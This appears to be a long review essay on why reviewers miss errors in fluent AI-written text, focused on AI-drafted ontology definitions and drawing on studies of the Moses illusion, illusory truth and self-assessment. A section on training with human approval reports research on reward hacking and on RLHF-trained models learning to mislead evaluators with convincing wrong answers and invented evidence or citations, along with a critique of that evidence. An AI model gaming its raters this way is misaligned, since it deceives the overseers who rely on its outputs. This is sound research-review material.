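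More importantly, the team left out any planted error that raters couldn't identify without outside knowledge of the subject. This was sensible for their purposes, but it means that the 44% provides little evidence about the errors that matter most for the gaslighting effect. One such error, which was not planted, appeared in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narration said that DNA replicates in prophase I, when it actually replicates before the division begins. EduPanel correctly flagged this, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially right, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

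### Noticing an error and acting on it

The raters changed their own scores in only 21% of the 312 cases where they saw a planted error, compared with 17% of the 960 cases where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without changing their own rating.

This is weak evidence that people fail to act on what they notice, because the raters had already scored the videos. A rater who thought the AI's score was wrong had good reason to keep their own. When raters revised their scores on planted errors, about one in six revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. By contrast, when an ontology editor notices an error in a draft, the error stays there unless the editor rejects or corrects it.

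In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, so participants had to find the problem themselves. In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, since the total should be zero.

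The researchers traced 71 such cases. In 35 of them, participants ran a check that could expose the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. All but four of the failures therefore happened before anyone noticed a problem. Participants had full control of the code, though, and fixing it was their job.

Reviewers can't always act on the errors they notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, but intervention as a separate process. To intervene, a person needs the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and a workable way to do it. A curator may notice that a definition is wrong but have no permission to edit it, while an editor with permission may not know the correct definition. An organisation can also make rejection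 harder for every reviewer, as the Cell Ontology does with its narrow grounds for rejecting cell descriptions.

### What a study of ontology definitions would need

Researchers can't calculate d′ or c from the rating gap in the DRAGON-AI study, because nobody established which definitions were wrong. A study to measure d′ and c would start with definitions that specialists had checked. Each wrong definition could have a correct version, with each reviewer seeing only one of the two. For example, the wrong definition of cystathioninuria could have "blood" where the correct one has "urine". Both versions should follow the house style, so that complaints about wording don't count as hits. The set should also include correct definitions that look odd and real mistakes from AI drafts, since planted errors may be easier to spot.

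The same reviewers should judge definitions inside and outside their own subject. Otherwise, a difference between specialists and non-specialists could mean only that some people are stricter. Reviewers should rate how well they know the topic before they see the definition, so that finding an obvious mistake can't raise their rating. A short test of the subject would be better still. Confidence reported afterward is a poor substitute for these measures of knowledge. Dissanayake and colleagues report that when participants in the programming study failed to fix a hidden defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

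Each reviewer would then rate how likely a definition is to contain a false statement and say whether they would approve it, edit it, reject it or pass it to a specialist. If unfamiliarity makes reviewers worse at telling correct definitions from incorrect ones, d′ will be lower outside their subject. If they can still tell the difference but hesitate to object, d′ will stay the same and c will rise. Both effects could occur at once. A reviewer who rates a definition as probably false but approves it has noticed the problem without acting on it.

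The study would also need many definitions. With 20 wrong ones and 80 correct ones, the standard error of Ana's d′ would be about 0.34, so her true value could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8. Averaging over many reviewers would narrow the range.

It would take less work to start by having specialists check some of the definitions that the DRAGON-AI evaluators have already rated. If an accuracy score of 1 or 2 counted as an objection, the hit rate and false-alarm rate could be calculated at each level of confidence, along with d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias). This still wouldn't show whether knowledge of the subject explained the differences between levels.

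## Why wrong AI text looks right

A single wrong word can make an otherwise correct definition false. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (Feng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an AI-written definition that closely follows the ontology's own wording but has "pterygoid bone" where the original has "sphenoid bone". The sphenoid is in the base of the skull, behind the eyes, and has two projections on its underside called the pterygoid processes. Many reptiles and birds have a separate pterygoid bone, but adult humans do not. The wrong term therefore uses a real anatomical word from the right part of the head, and a reader who half remembers that word may even find it reassuring.

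### What a non-specialist can check

The same swap is easy to reproduce with a simpler structure, the foramen rotundum, a hole in the skull that carries a nerve towards the middle of the face. These two definitions are made up for illustration:

- **Correct:** an opening in the sphenoid bone that transmits the maxillary nerve
- **Wrong:** an opening in the pterygoid bone that transmits the maxillary nerve

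| Check | Correct version | Wrong version | Takes knowledge of anatomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Passes | Passes | No |
| Genus and differentia | Passes | Passes | No |
| Avoids repeating the term it defines | Passes | Passes | No |
| Uses real anatomical words | Passes | Passes | No, a dictionary is enough |
| Names the right bone | Passes | **Fails** | Yes |

A reviewer who doesn't know skull anatomy could look up the foramen in a minute or two, but nothing in the wrong version gives them a reason to. To catch the error, they would have to look up every noun in every definition.

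Good style used to be some evidence that a definition was correct. A person who can write a tidy definition in the house style of an anatomy ontology has usually spent time with anatomists, or at least taken care. Suppose that 10% of human drafts are wrong, and that 90% of the correct drafts follow the house style but only 45% of the wrong ones do. About 5% of the drafts in good style would then be wrong, so a reviewer could reasonably check them a little less carefully. Now suppose that an LLM's drafts are also wrong 10% of the time, but 90% of them follow the style whether they are right or wrong. Then 10% of its drafts in good style would be wrong, and reviewers who still relied on style as they did with human drafts would underestimate the risk by about half.

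The worked examples in DRAGON-AI's prompt help make wrong definitions look right. They give the model the sentence pattern and typical vocabulary, but no facts about the new term beyond what they contain. Toro and colleagues add that LLMs' training data already included the common patterns of these ontologies. The imitation was imperfect in 2023, when evaluators still marked the AI's definitions down on consistency.

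### Similarity scores have the same weakness

The simplest automatic scores count the words a draft shares with a reference definition, so they can rank a false definition above a correct one. The wrong definition of the foramen rotundum shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference and scores 0.91 out of 1. A correct paraphrase, "a hole through the sphenoid for the maxillary nerve", shares only five words with the reference and scores 0.50.

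Toro and colleagues used BERTScore, which uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. A paraphrase therefore gets credit for "hole" in place of "opening". But "pterygoid" probably gets a good deal of credit too, because the two bones appear in similar sentences.

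The scale is also misleading. Definitions picked at random already scored 0.84, so DRAGON-AI's 0.92 is only about halfway between random and a perfect match. Part of the remaining gap is harmless because, as Toro and colleagues point out, there are many valid ways to define a term, but the score doesn't show how much of the gap is error. Feng and colleagues conclude that software should check a draft against the ontology's own entities and logical rules as well as against a reference text.

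### Clear explanations

Most evidence about what makes people accept wrong AI text comes from fields other than ontology editing. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. That rate is for GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but readers' reactions to the answers are still instructive.

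Twelve programmers, most of them students, had 20 minutes to judge answers to up to eight of the questions. For each question they saw a human answer and a ChatGPT answer in the same format, and ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. They could search the web and run the code, but they still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. When the researchers asked why, seven of the twelve cited the logical explanations and the thorough, easy-to-read solutions.

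Six of the twelve participants in a study by Kabir and colleagues blamed their own lack of expertise for missing errors. The researchers found no significant link between missed errors and familiarity with the topic, but a study that small could easily fail to detect a real one.

The programmers also guessed correctly which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, often from its formal language and neat structure. They could therefore recognise ChatGPT's style and still believe its wrong answers. Kabir and colleagues compared another 2,000 pairs of answers by counting words of different types. The ChatGPT answers scored 21% higher for analytical language and 13% higher for confident language, and had 83% fewer fillers such as "I mean".

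The paper reports that participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and that 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so a random choice among them would be wrong 63% of the time, which makes the 77% less damning. The bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't vary the style of the answers, so people's explanations of their own mistakes don't prove that style caused them.

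### Assertive wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the style of AI text. They gave several LLMs the same writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or explaining how to do something, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) then marked whether each response contained a factual error, and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

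| Hidden instruction | Error rate according to crowdworkers | Error rate according to the researchers | Most that crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every error the crowdworkers marked was real, so the true catch rates were probably lower. Crowdworkers thought the authoritative responses had the fewest errors, but those responses had at least as many as the others.

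The error rates the researchers found are rough. The 300 responses they checked were split among five versions of the instructions, about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. The researchers also knew the purpose of the experiment, and the cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. These problems don't affect the comparison between the crowdworkers' figures, which fell by more than two thirds from cautious to authoritative wording.

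Complex language had no such effect. The researchers also gave the LLMs hidden instructions to write either for a child or with long words and technical terms. Crowdworkers reported errors at about the same rate in the simple and complex responses (5.1% and 4.4%), although the simple ones had more errors by the researchers' count. Technical vocabulary by itself may therefore be less persuasive than a confident tone.

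People's general impression of a text's quality can also affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with a request it wasn't written for. Crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the facts hadn't changed. If curators do the same, they may rate a polished definition as more accurate than an equally accurate but clumsy one. This is another reason not to read the accuracy scores in the DRAGON-AI study as a count of errors.

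Ontology definitions are assertive by convention. In a definition such as "The large nerve cells whose axons pass to the olfactory cortex", the house style would remove a word like "probably". A curator therefore cannot rely on hedging to identify a doubtful definition, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people across their main experiments read an LLM's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimate the probability that each one was correct. One part of the study varied the wording of the explanations, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so they had to judge mainly by how the explanation read.

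Participants overestimated the LLMs' accuracy when they read ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The LLMs' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were a better guide to which answers were correct. When the researchers matched the wording to those probabilities, so that an uncertain answer began with uncertain language, participants estimated accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

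Greater trust in long answers doesn't necessarily mean that people miss more errors in them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words. The researchers planted errors in seven of them by leaving sound reasoning in place but changing the conclusion so that it no longer followed.

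| Length of answer | Wrong answers judged correctly (95% interval) | Correct answers judged correctly (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 71% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Length made little difference when the answer was correct. When it was wrong, people did best with medium-length answers and worst with short ones, so longer text wasn't consistently more convincing.

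The advantage of medium length may not be real, though. There were only seven wrong answers, so each of the three length groups had two or three, and the researchers sorted the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each one at three lengths. One unusually easy question could have produced the peak. The low scores for short and long answers are more striking, because guessing would get 50% of these yes-or-no judgements right and people did worse than that with the explanation in front of them. They didn't need outside knowledge to spot the errors. Some noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

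Cell Ontology editors now request definitions of 80 to 120 words. The practical worry is that these contain more claims than a one-sentence definition does, and any of those claims could be an error like the one about the pterygoid bone.

### When readers can work out the answer

Some readers do catch errors in polished text. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. The students accepted the wrong solutions only 7.9% of the time and rejected the correct ones 21.1% of the time. Pooling those rates gives a d′ of about 2.2, twice that of the EduPanel raters, and a c of about −0.3, which means the students were biased toward rejecting solutions.

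These students had all taken or were taking a course in mechanics or electromagnetism, and the problems tested basic concepts, so many could solve them without the AI's help. The style of a solution hardly matters to readers who already have their own answer. Students may also have been more wary than usual, because the survey first asked how confident they were in detecting AI hallucinations, and half of the solutions were wrong. With only two wrong solutions, the result could also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Still, it suggests that surface cues most influence readers who have little else to judge by.

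### Training on human approval

Developers may make the problem worse without meaning to. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three steps:

1. People rate or compare an LLM's answers.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. They adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Training is meant to produce better answers, but it rewards whatever raters like. If raters can't tell wrong answers from right ones, a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a correct one. Researchers say a model is reward hacking when it scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse at the goal itself.

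Hosking and colleagues found signs that raters' preferences have this weakness. When crowdworkers scored responses overall, a refusal to answer lowered the score much more than a factual error did. Their quality ratings also correlated with how assertive the text sounded (0.68). Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other tested models of the same rated quality. This is only weak evidence that the training made it more assertive, because it comes from one model.

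Fake citations can also make wrong AI text look right. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the difference between an answer that looks sourced and one that is sourced shows only when somebody checks, and that preference collection leaves out this laborious step. A busy editor may be tempted to skip it too when an AI-drafted definition comes with a list of references.

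The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They measured how often people approved wrong answers from an LLM before and after RLHF, using two tasks:

- **Reading comprehension.** The LLM chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage available.
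- **Programming.** The LLM wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

For the reading task, the team used one reward model that imitated human judgements of arguments about such passages and another that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had noticed that people usually write only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

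| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the LLMs were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often overall. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes on answers from before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after it. When the LLMs were trained on actual correctness instead, their wrong answers misled people far less often.

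RLHF changed the LLM's answers in ways that resemble the cues in the other experiments. Before RLHF, an argument sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, a reader cited invented economic statistics as the reason for agreeing. The LLM's wrong programs also became harder to read, and more of them passed the tests that people thought to write.

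### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that this experiment doesn't show what ordinary RLHF does. They reran part of it with the original code and found that the trained LLM gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code had cut the passages so short that they no longer contained enough text to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. The LLM therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so training could only make its arguments sound more convincing.

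The team then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the LLM reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, no better than guessing, to 72%. When they removed the same text from the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain, but the missing text alone doesn't explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose.

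This reversal applies only to the reading task with general preferences, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human readers. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the cuts were milder and about a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues respond that the original paper never mentioned the cuts or the withheld passage. The paper did present its method as standard practice. The increases of 18 to 24 percentage points are therefore a poor estimate of what RLHF does in a well-built system.

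Neither side disputes the incentive. Carroll had earlier argued with Williams and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, rewards manipulation of the users who are vulnerable to it. The two sides disagree about how much the people giving feedback can check. A reward model without the passage does not realistically represent careful training, but it is quite like a curator judging a definition from an unfamiliar field, who also has only the text to go by.

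The two OpenAI models in the DRAGON-AI study had been through RLHF, but Toro and colleagues didn't compare them with versions that hadn't, so the study doesn't show whether RLHF made their wrong definitions more convincing. An ontology team could create the same incentive as RLHF on a small scale by training a drafting model on its editors' approvals. If some editors were unsure of the biology, their approvals would teach the model to write definitions that unsure editors approve. Feng and colleagues instead trained some of their models on published definitions, which at least gives the models curated text to copy.

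## How subject knowledge exposes an error, and whether reviewers know when they lack it

A reviewer who rejects the definition that puts the foramen rotundum in the "pterygoid bone" has gone through four steps:

1. They know that the hole is in the sphenoid bone.
2. They recall this while reading the definition.
3. They notice that the definition conflicts with it.
4. They trust their memory over the text, and object.

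A novice usually fails at step 1 and so can't complete the later steps. An anatomist rarely fails there, but may read too quickly to recall the fact, or recall it so loosely that "pterygoid" seems close enough. Anyone can fail at step 4. A novice with half-remembered anatomy may assume that the mistake is their own, and an anatomist may wonder whether the terminology has changed. The DRAGON-AI evaluators who felt "gaslit" may well have reached this step and been unable to settle their doubt.

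Because an objection needs all four steps, small failure rates at each step can add up to many missed errors. As an invented example, suppose an expert knows 95% of the relevant facts, recalls them 80% of the time, then notices the conflict 85% of the time and objects 90% of the time. The expert would catch 58% of errors. A novice who knows 20% of the facts and does equally well at the other steps would catch 12%. The share of relevant facts a reviewer knows therefore limits the catch rate, and even an expert's catch rate can fall well below that limit.

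### Missing an error despite knowing the fact

Psychologists have studied failures at the middle steps since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark. Most people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's, an error now called the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants in the original study answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they had been warned that some questions might be distorted. The rate fell to 26.5% when the researchers turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name, a task closer to reviewing definitions.

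Readers overlook the wrong word only when it is similar enough to the right one. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. The usual explanation is that readers check only whether a sentence roughly fits what they know. *The Moses illusion* quotes an account by Park and Reder in which detection takes two passes, one that flags a possible mismatch and another that inspects it carefully. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God about water, so the sentence passes the rough check and readers never start the careful one.

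Similar sounds also strengthen the illusion, for example when two names have the same number of syllables and the same first vowel. "Glutaminergic", the mistake in the Cell Ontology's definition of the mitral cell, has as many syllables as "glutamatergic", begins the same way and refers to a closely related chemical. Neuroscientists could easily miss it, although nobody has tested whether these similarities are why the mistake remained in the definition.

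Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of them distorted, and told them to choose "can't say" if a question couldn't be answered. On average, the students chose it for 7.9 of the 20 distorted questions and 2.1 of the 20 sound ones. If those answers count as objections, the hit rate is 39%, the false-alarm rate is 11%, d′ is about 1.0 and c is about 0.8, close to the figures for the EduPanel raters.

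Some of these students didn't know the facts. In a separate check, students from the same population knew 69.7% of them, which would be about 14 of the 20. Even if every correct objection came from a student who knew the fact, they caught at most 57% of the errors they had the knowledge to catch. Similarly, in Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake the role of knowledge neglect in misinformation* (2020), Duke undergraduates missed the error in 41% of distorted questions despite knowing the correct fact.

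Carelessness explains only a little of this. In two further experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach, letting participants win or lose money on their answers reduced the illusion only slightly. The frequency of errors also matters, as it did in the blood cell experiment that Epping and colleagues analysed. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found that people caught more distortions when distortions were more common.

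### What expertise adds

Most Moses questions test facts that people learned once and seldom use. Experts regularly use the facts of their field, so they might be immune to the illusion in that field. Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested this in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* with graduate students in biology and history, who answered distorted questions from both fields while watching for errors. One history question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) An article in The Conversation gives the biology example "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?"

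The biology and history students fell for fewer distortions in their own field and were less likely to repeat the errors later. Each group answered both sets of questions, so the result can't be explained by one group being stricter or more attentive. This is the clearest evidence that subject knowledge itself helps people catch false statements, and the DRAGON-AI study has nothing comparable.

However, expertise didn't eliminate the illusion, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the errors. The students must have looked at the wrong words, so skipping over them can't be the whole explanation. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge truth by shortcuts instead of retrieving what they know. But graduate students are still fairly new to their fields, so senior scientists might do better.

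### Familiar wording

People also tend to believe statements more when they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical experiment, people rate how interesting some statements are and later judge whether those statements and some new ones are true.

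Researchers used to assume that repetition made false statements more believable only when people didn't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), with statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". They found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the relevant fact. They also compared two explanations: people search their memory and rely on how easily a statement reads only if they find nothing, or they accept a statement that reads easily without searching. Their data fitted the second explanation better.

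That conclusion now looks too strong. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalysed seven data sets, including theirs, with a revised version of the first explanation, and neither explanation did better than the other. The revision takes into account that a false statement is a poor reminder of the knowledge that refutes it. "Nocturnal animals sleep during the day" closely matches what a reader remembers. "Nocturnal animals sleep during the night" matches it less well, and the reader must also notice that the statement conflicts with the memory. The same would be true of definitions, so a curator may find it easier to confirm a correct one than to refute a wrong one.

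Two new experiments in the same paper favoured the explanation in which memory comes first. In one, 198 people judged 120 statements, and repetition had a smaller effect on absurd falsehoods than on plausible ones. In the other, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the useful hint was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Students told true statements from false ones much better after a useful hint than after an irrelevant one, though the useful hint didn't reduce the effect of repetition. Some students may have learned the fact from the hint instead of remembering it. Either way, having the relevant fact in view helped, and a curator who reads a draft beside its source has the same advantage.

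Text is repeated in ontologies because people copy it. A curator who has seen the same sentence about mitral cells in two databases may trust it more the third time, even though all three copies come from one source.

### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

Scientists should be as well equipped as anyone to catch errors about their own research. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about scientific papers and asked the scientists who wrote the papers to judge its answers. The system ran on Mixtral, a small open model that newer ones have overtaken, so the number of errors is a poor guide to how current systems perform. The kinds of error the scientists noticed are more informative.

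The team began with 68 questions that two scientists had written about their own papers. One question was how an array of microphones had gone through shakedown testing (trial runs to find faults). The AI described a test in which 8 of the 185 microphones needed replacing. The scientist commented that the answer was accurate but left out the main shakedown test, which came first and provided most of the lessons. The scientist labelled the answer incomplete and a chronological error. A model developer working on the same project labelled it "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing".

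The developer saw that something important was missing, and was labelling the scientist's written feedback rather than checking the answer without it. The example therefore shows only that the two people described a problem differently, not that one of them couldn't see it, although Martin-Boyle and colleagues present it as an error that the developer missed. Across all 68 answers, the two scientists and the developer used 49 distinct labels. The scientists and the developer shared 20 of these, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer.

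The second part of the study is more useful. Ten other scientists, all recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center and with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. They then read the AI's answers for the first time, giving their reactions out loud and noting any faults they saw. Then they went through the answers again with a list of 34 questions about possible types of error. The table shows how many scientists found some of these types at each stage:

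| Type of error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea but wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out references or source material | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented or wrong citation details | 1 | 8 |

Without prompting, the scientists caught errors that would sound fine to most readers. One scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, and the AI wrote that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. All four are real optical processes, but the scientist pointed out that such a device works by diffraction, as its name indicates. Another asked about the benefits of a crash-safety system during "nominal operation" and saw at once that the AI didn't treat a crash and nominal operation as mutually exclusive.

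The list helped most with citations. Without it, only one scientist had set out to check them, and another noticed a mistake because it was in their own name. With the list, eight found citation errors according to the paper's table, though the text mentions only five. Finding a wrong journal or page number takes no knowledge of aeroacoustics, only the decision to look it up, which a list can prompt. These scientists already knew the facts about optics, which a list can't supply.

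No comparison group read the answers twice without a list, so some of the new finds may have come from the second look. The counts show how many scientists found a type of error at least once, not how many errors they missed. The scientists also found the long list tiring.

Omissions are especially hard for novices to detect. One of the ten worried that someone who hadn't read the paper closely would never know that the AI had ignored an important section. A suspicious reader could at least look up a word like "pterygoid", but has nothing to look up when the AI leaves something out.

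### Looking up what the reviewer doesn't know

A reviewer who lacks a fact can often find it, but doing so can take effort. For *Automatic Glossary of Clinical Terminology*, Remy and Demeester (2023) used a version of GPT-3.5 to write 422,070 definitions of medical terms from SnomedCT, a large clinical ontology. Language-processing practitioners with biomedical expertise rated 175 of them. Even these raters needed several internet searches per definition, because one search often didn't cover every point they had to verify. For example, they had to check whether a condition called divergence paralysis involves an inability to turn the eyes outwards.

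They found no incorrect information in 83% of the definitions, so about one in six had at least a minor mistake. Their ratings for factual accuracy were almost uncorrelated with those for fluency. This contrasts encouragingly with Hosking's crowdworkers, whose general impression of a text affected their judgement of its facts. Checking each point may have prevented that effect, but most definitions got top marks on both scales, which leaves little room for a correlation to show.

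Assuming each definition takes five minutes to check, the whole glossary would take about 35,000 hours, or some 20 years of full-time work. The 2,874 terms in the Cell Ontology would take about 240 hours, or six weeks. Checking every definition is therefore realistic for a curated ontology, which adds a few terms at a time, but not for a machine-written glossary as large as this one.

An expert can save most of this time by going straight to the word that conflicts with what they know. A novice doesn't notice the conflict, and searching can also mislead them. Someone who pastes the mitral cell definition into a search engine may find the zebrafish database's copy, which also uses "glutaminergic", and take it as confirmation.

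### The Dunning–Kruger claim

Reviewers also have to realise that they need to look something up. Kruger and Dunning argued in 1999 that people who are bad at a task tend to overestimate how well they did, while people who are good at it tend to underestimate themselves. If that holds for reviewing, the reviewers who most need help will be the least likely to ask for it.

Critics such as Gignac and Zajenkowski have argued that the pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone who takes a 20-question test guesses that they got 13 right, whatever their real score. A bottom quarter averaging 8 would overestimate by 5, and a top quarter averaging 17 would underestimate by 4. The graph would look just like Kruger and Dunning's, even though neither group had any insight into its performance.

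The same thing happens when people have some insight. If their estimates follow

estimate = a + b × score, with b between 0 and 1,

then the overestimate is a − (1 − b) × score, which shrinks as the score rises. Luck adds to the effect. Some people in the bottom group had a bad day, and their estimates reflect how they usually do. To show that weak performers really are worse at judging themselves, researchers must separate skill from general overconfidence and from random error in people's estimates.

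This dispute is about whether weak performers are worse than strong ones at judging themselves. Its outcome matters less to an ontology team than whether low knowledge produces low confidence at all, and in the example where everyone guesses 13, it doesn't.

### How well AI users judge their own work

AI assistance can make it harder for people to assess their own performance, because they can't easily judge the quality of the AI's answers. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, and required them to consult GPT-4o at least once per problem. Participants thought they had got 16.5 right on average, but they actually averaged 13.0. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, and a large group who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

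| Group by score | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14.0 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15.0 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

With AI, every group overestimated its scores, including the best. The overestimate shrinks from the top row to the bottom, as in the Dunning–Kruger pattern, but this would happen simply because the estimates varied much less than the scores. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model that separates skill, bias and random error. They found a Dunning–Kruger effect in the earlier group without AI, but none among the AI users.

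Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random from the same person, the right one would have the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Under the same assumptions as in the d′ calculations, a rule that sent the least confident 30% of right answers for a second check would also send about 46% of wrong ones. This is better than checking answers at random, but more than half of the mistakes would still be missed.

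People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly did no better on the problems and overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). A curator who is new to neuroscience shouldn't expect skill with LLMs to make up for that inexperience.

In the first study, the data on people without AI came from an older sample, but a second study with 452 participants addressed that. Half used AI and half didn't, and they were promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern of results as in the first study.

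In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), however, 704 people predicted their scores on a six-item test, and the average prediction was too low in all five groups, by 0.93 items without AI and by 0.53 with an ordinary AI assistant. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Confidence also tracked correctness better than in Fernandes's study, at 75% without AI and 70% with it, on the scale where 50% is chance. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves therefore seems to depend on the task, and a team would have to test its own reviewers to know which they do.

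Participants in both studies were solving problems, whereas a reviewer judges a finished text and is even less likely to struggle. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that quick, fluent AI answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially novices. Similarly, research on the Moses illusion finds that people notice more distortions when a text is harder to process. A curator who had to define a mitral cell from scratch would quickly see how little they knew about it, but might not when reading a smooth draft.

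### The unsure novice and the confident one

Novices sometimes know that they lack subject knowledge. One EduPanel rater who accepted the false account of DNA replication commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. That rater is easier to protect than one who accepts it confidently, because doubt can lead a rater to look up the answer or ask for help.

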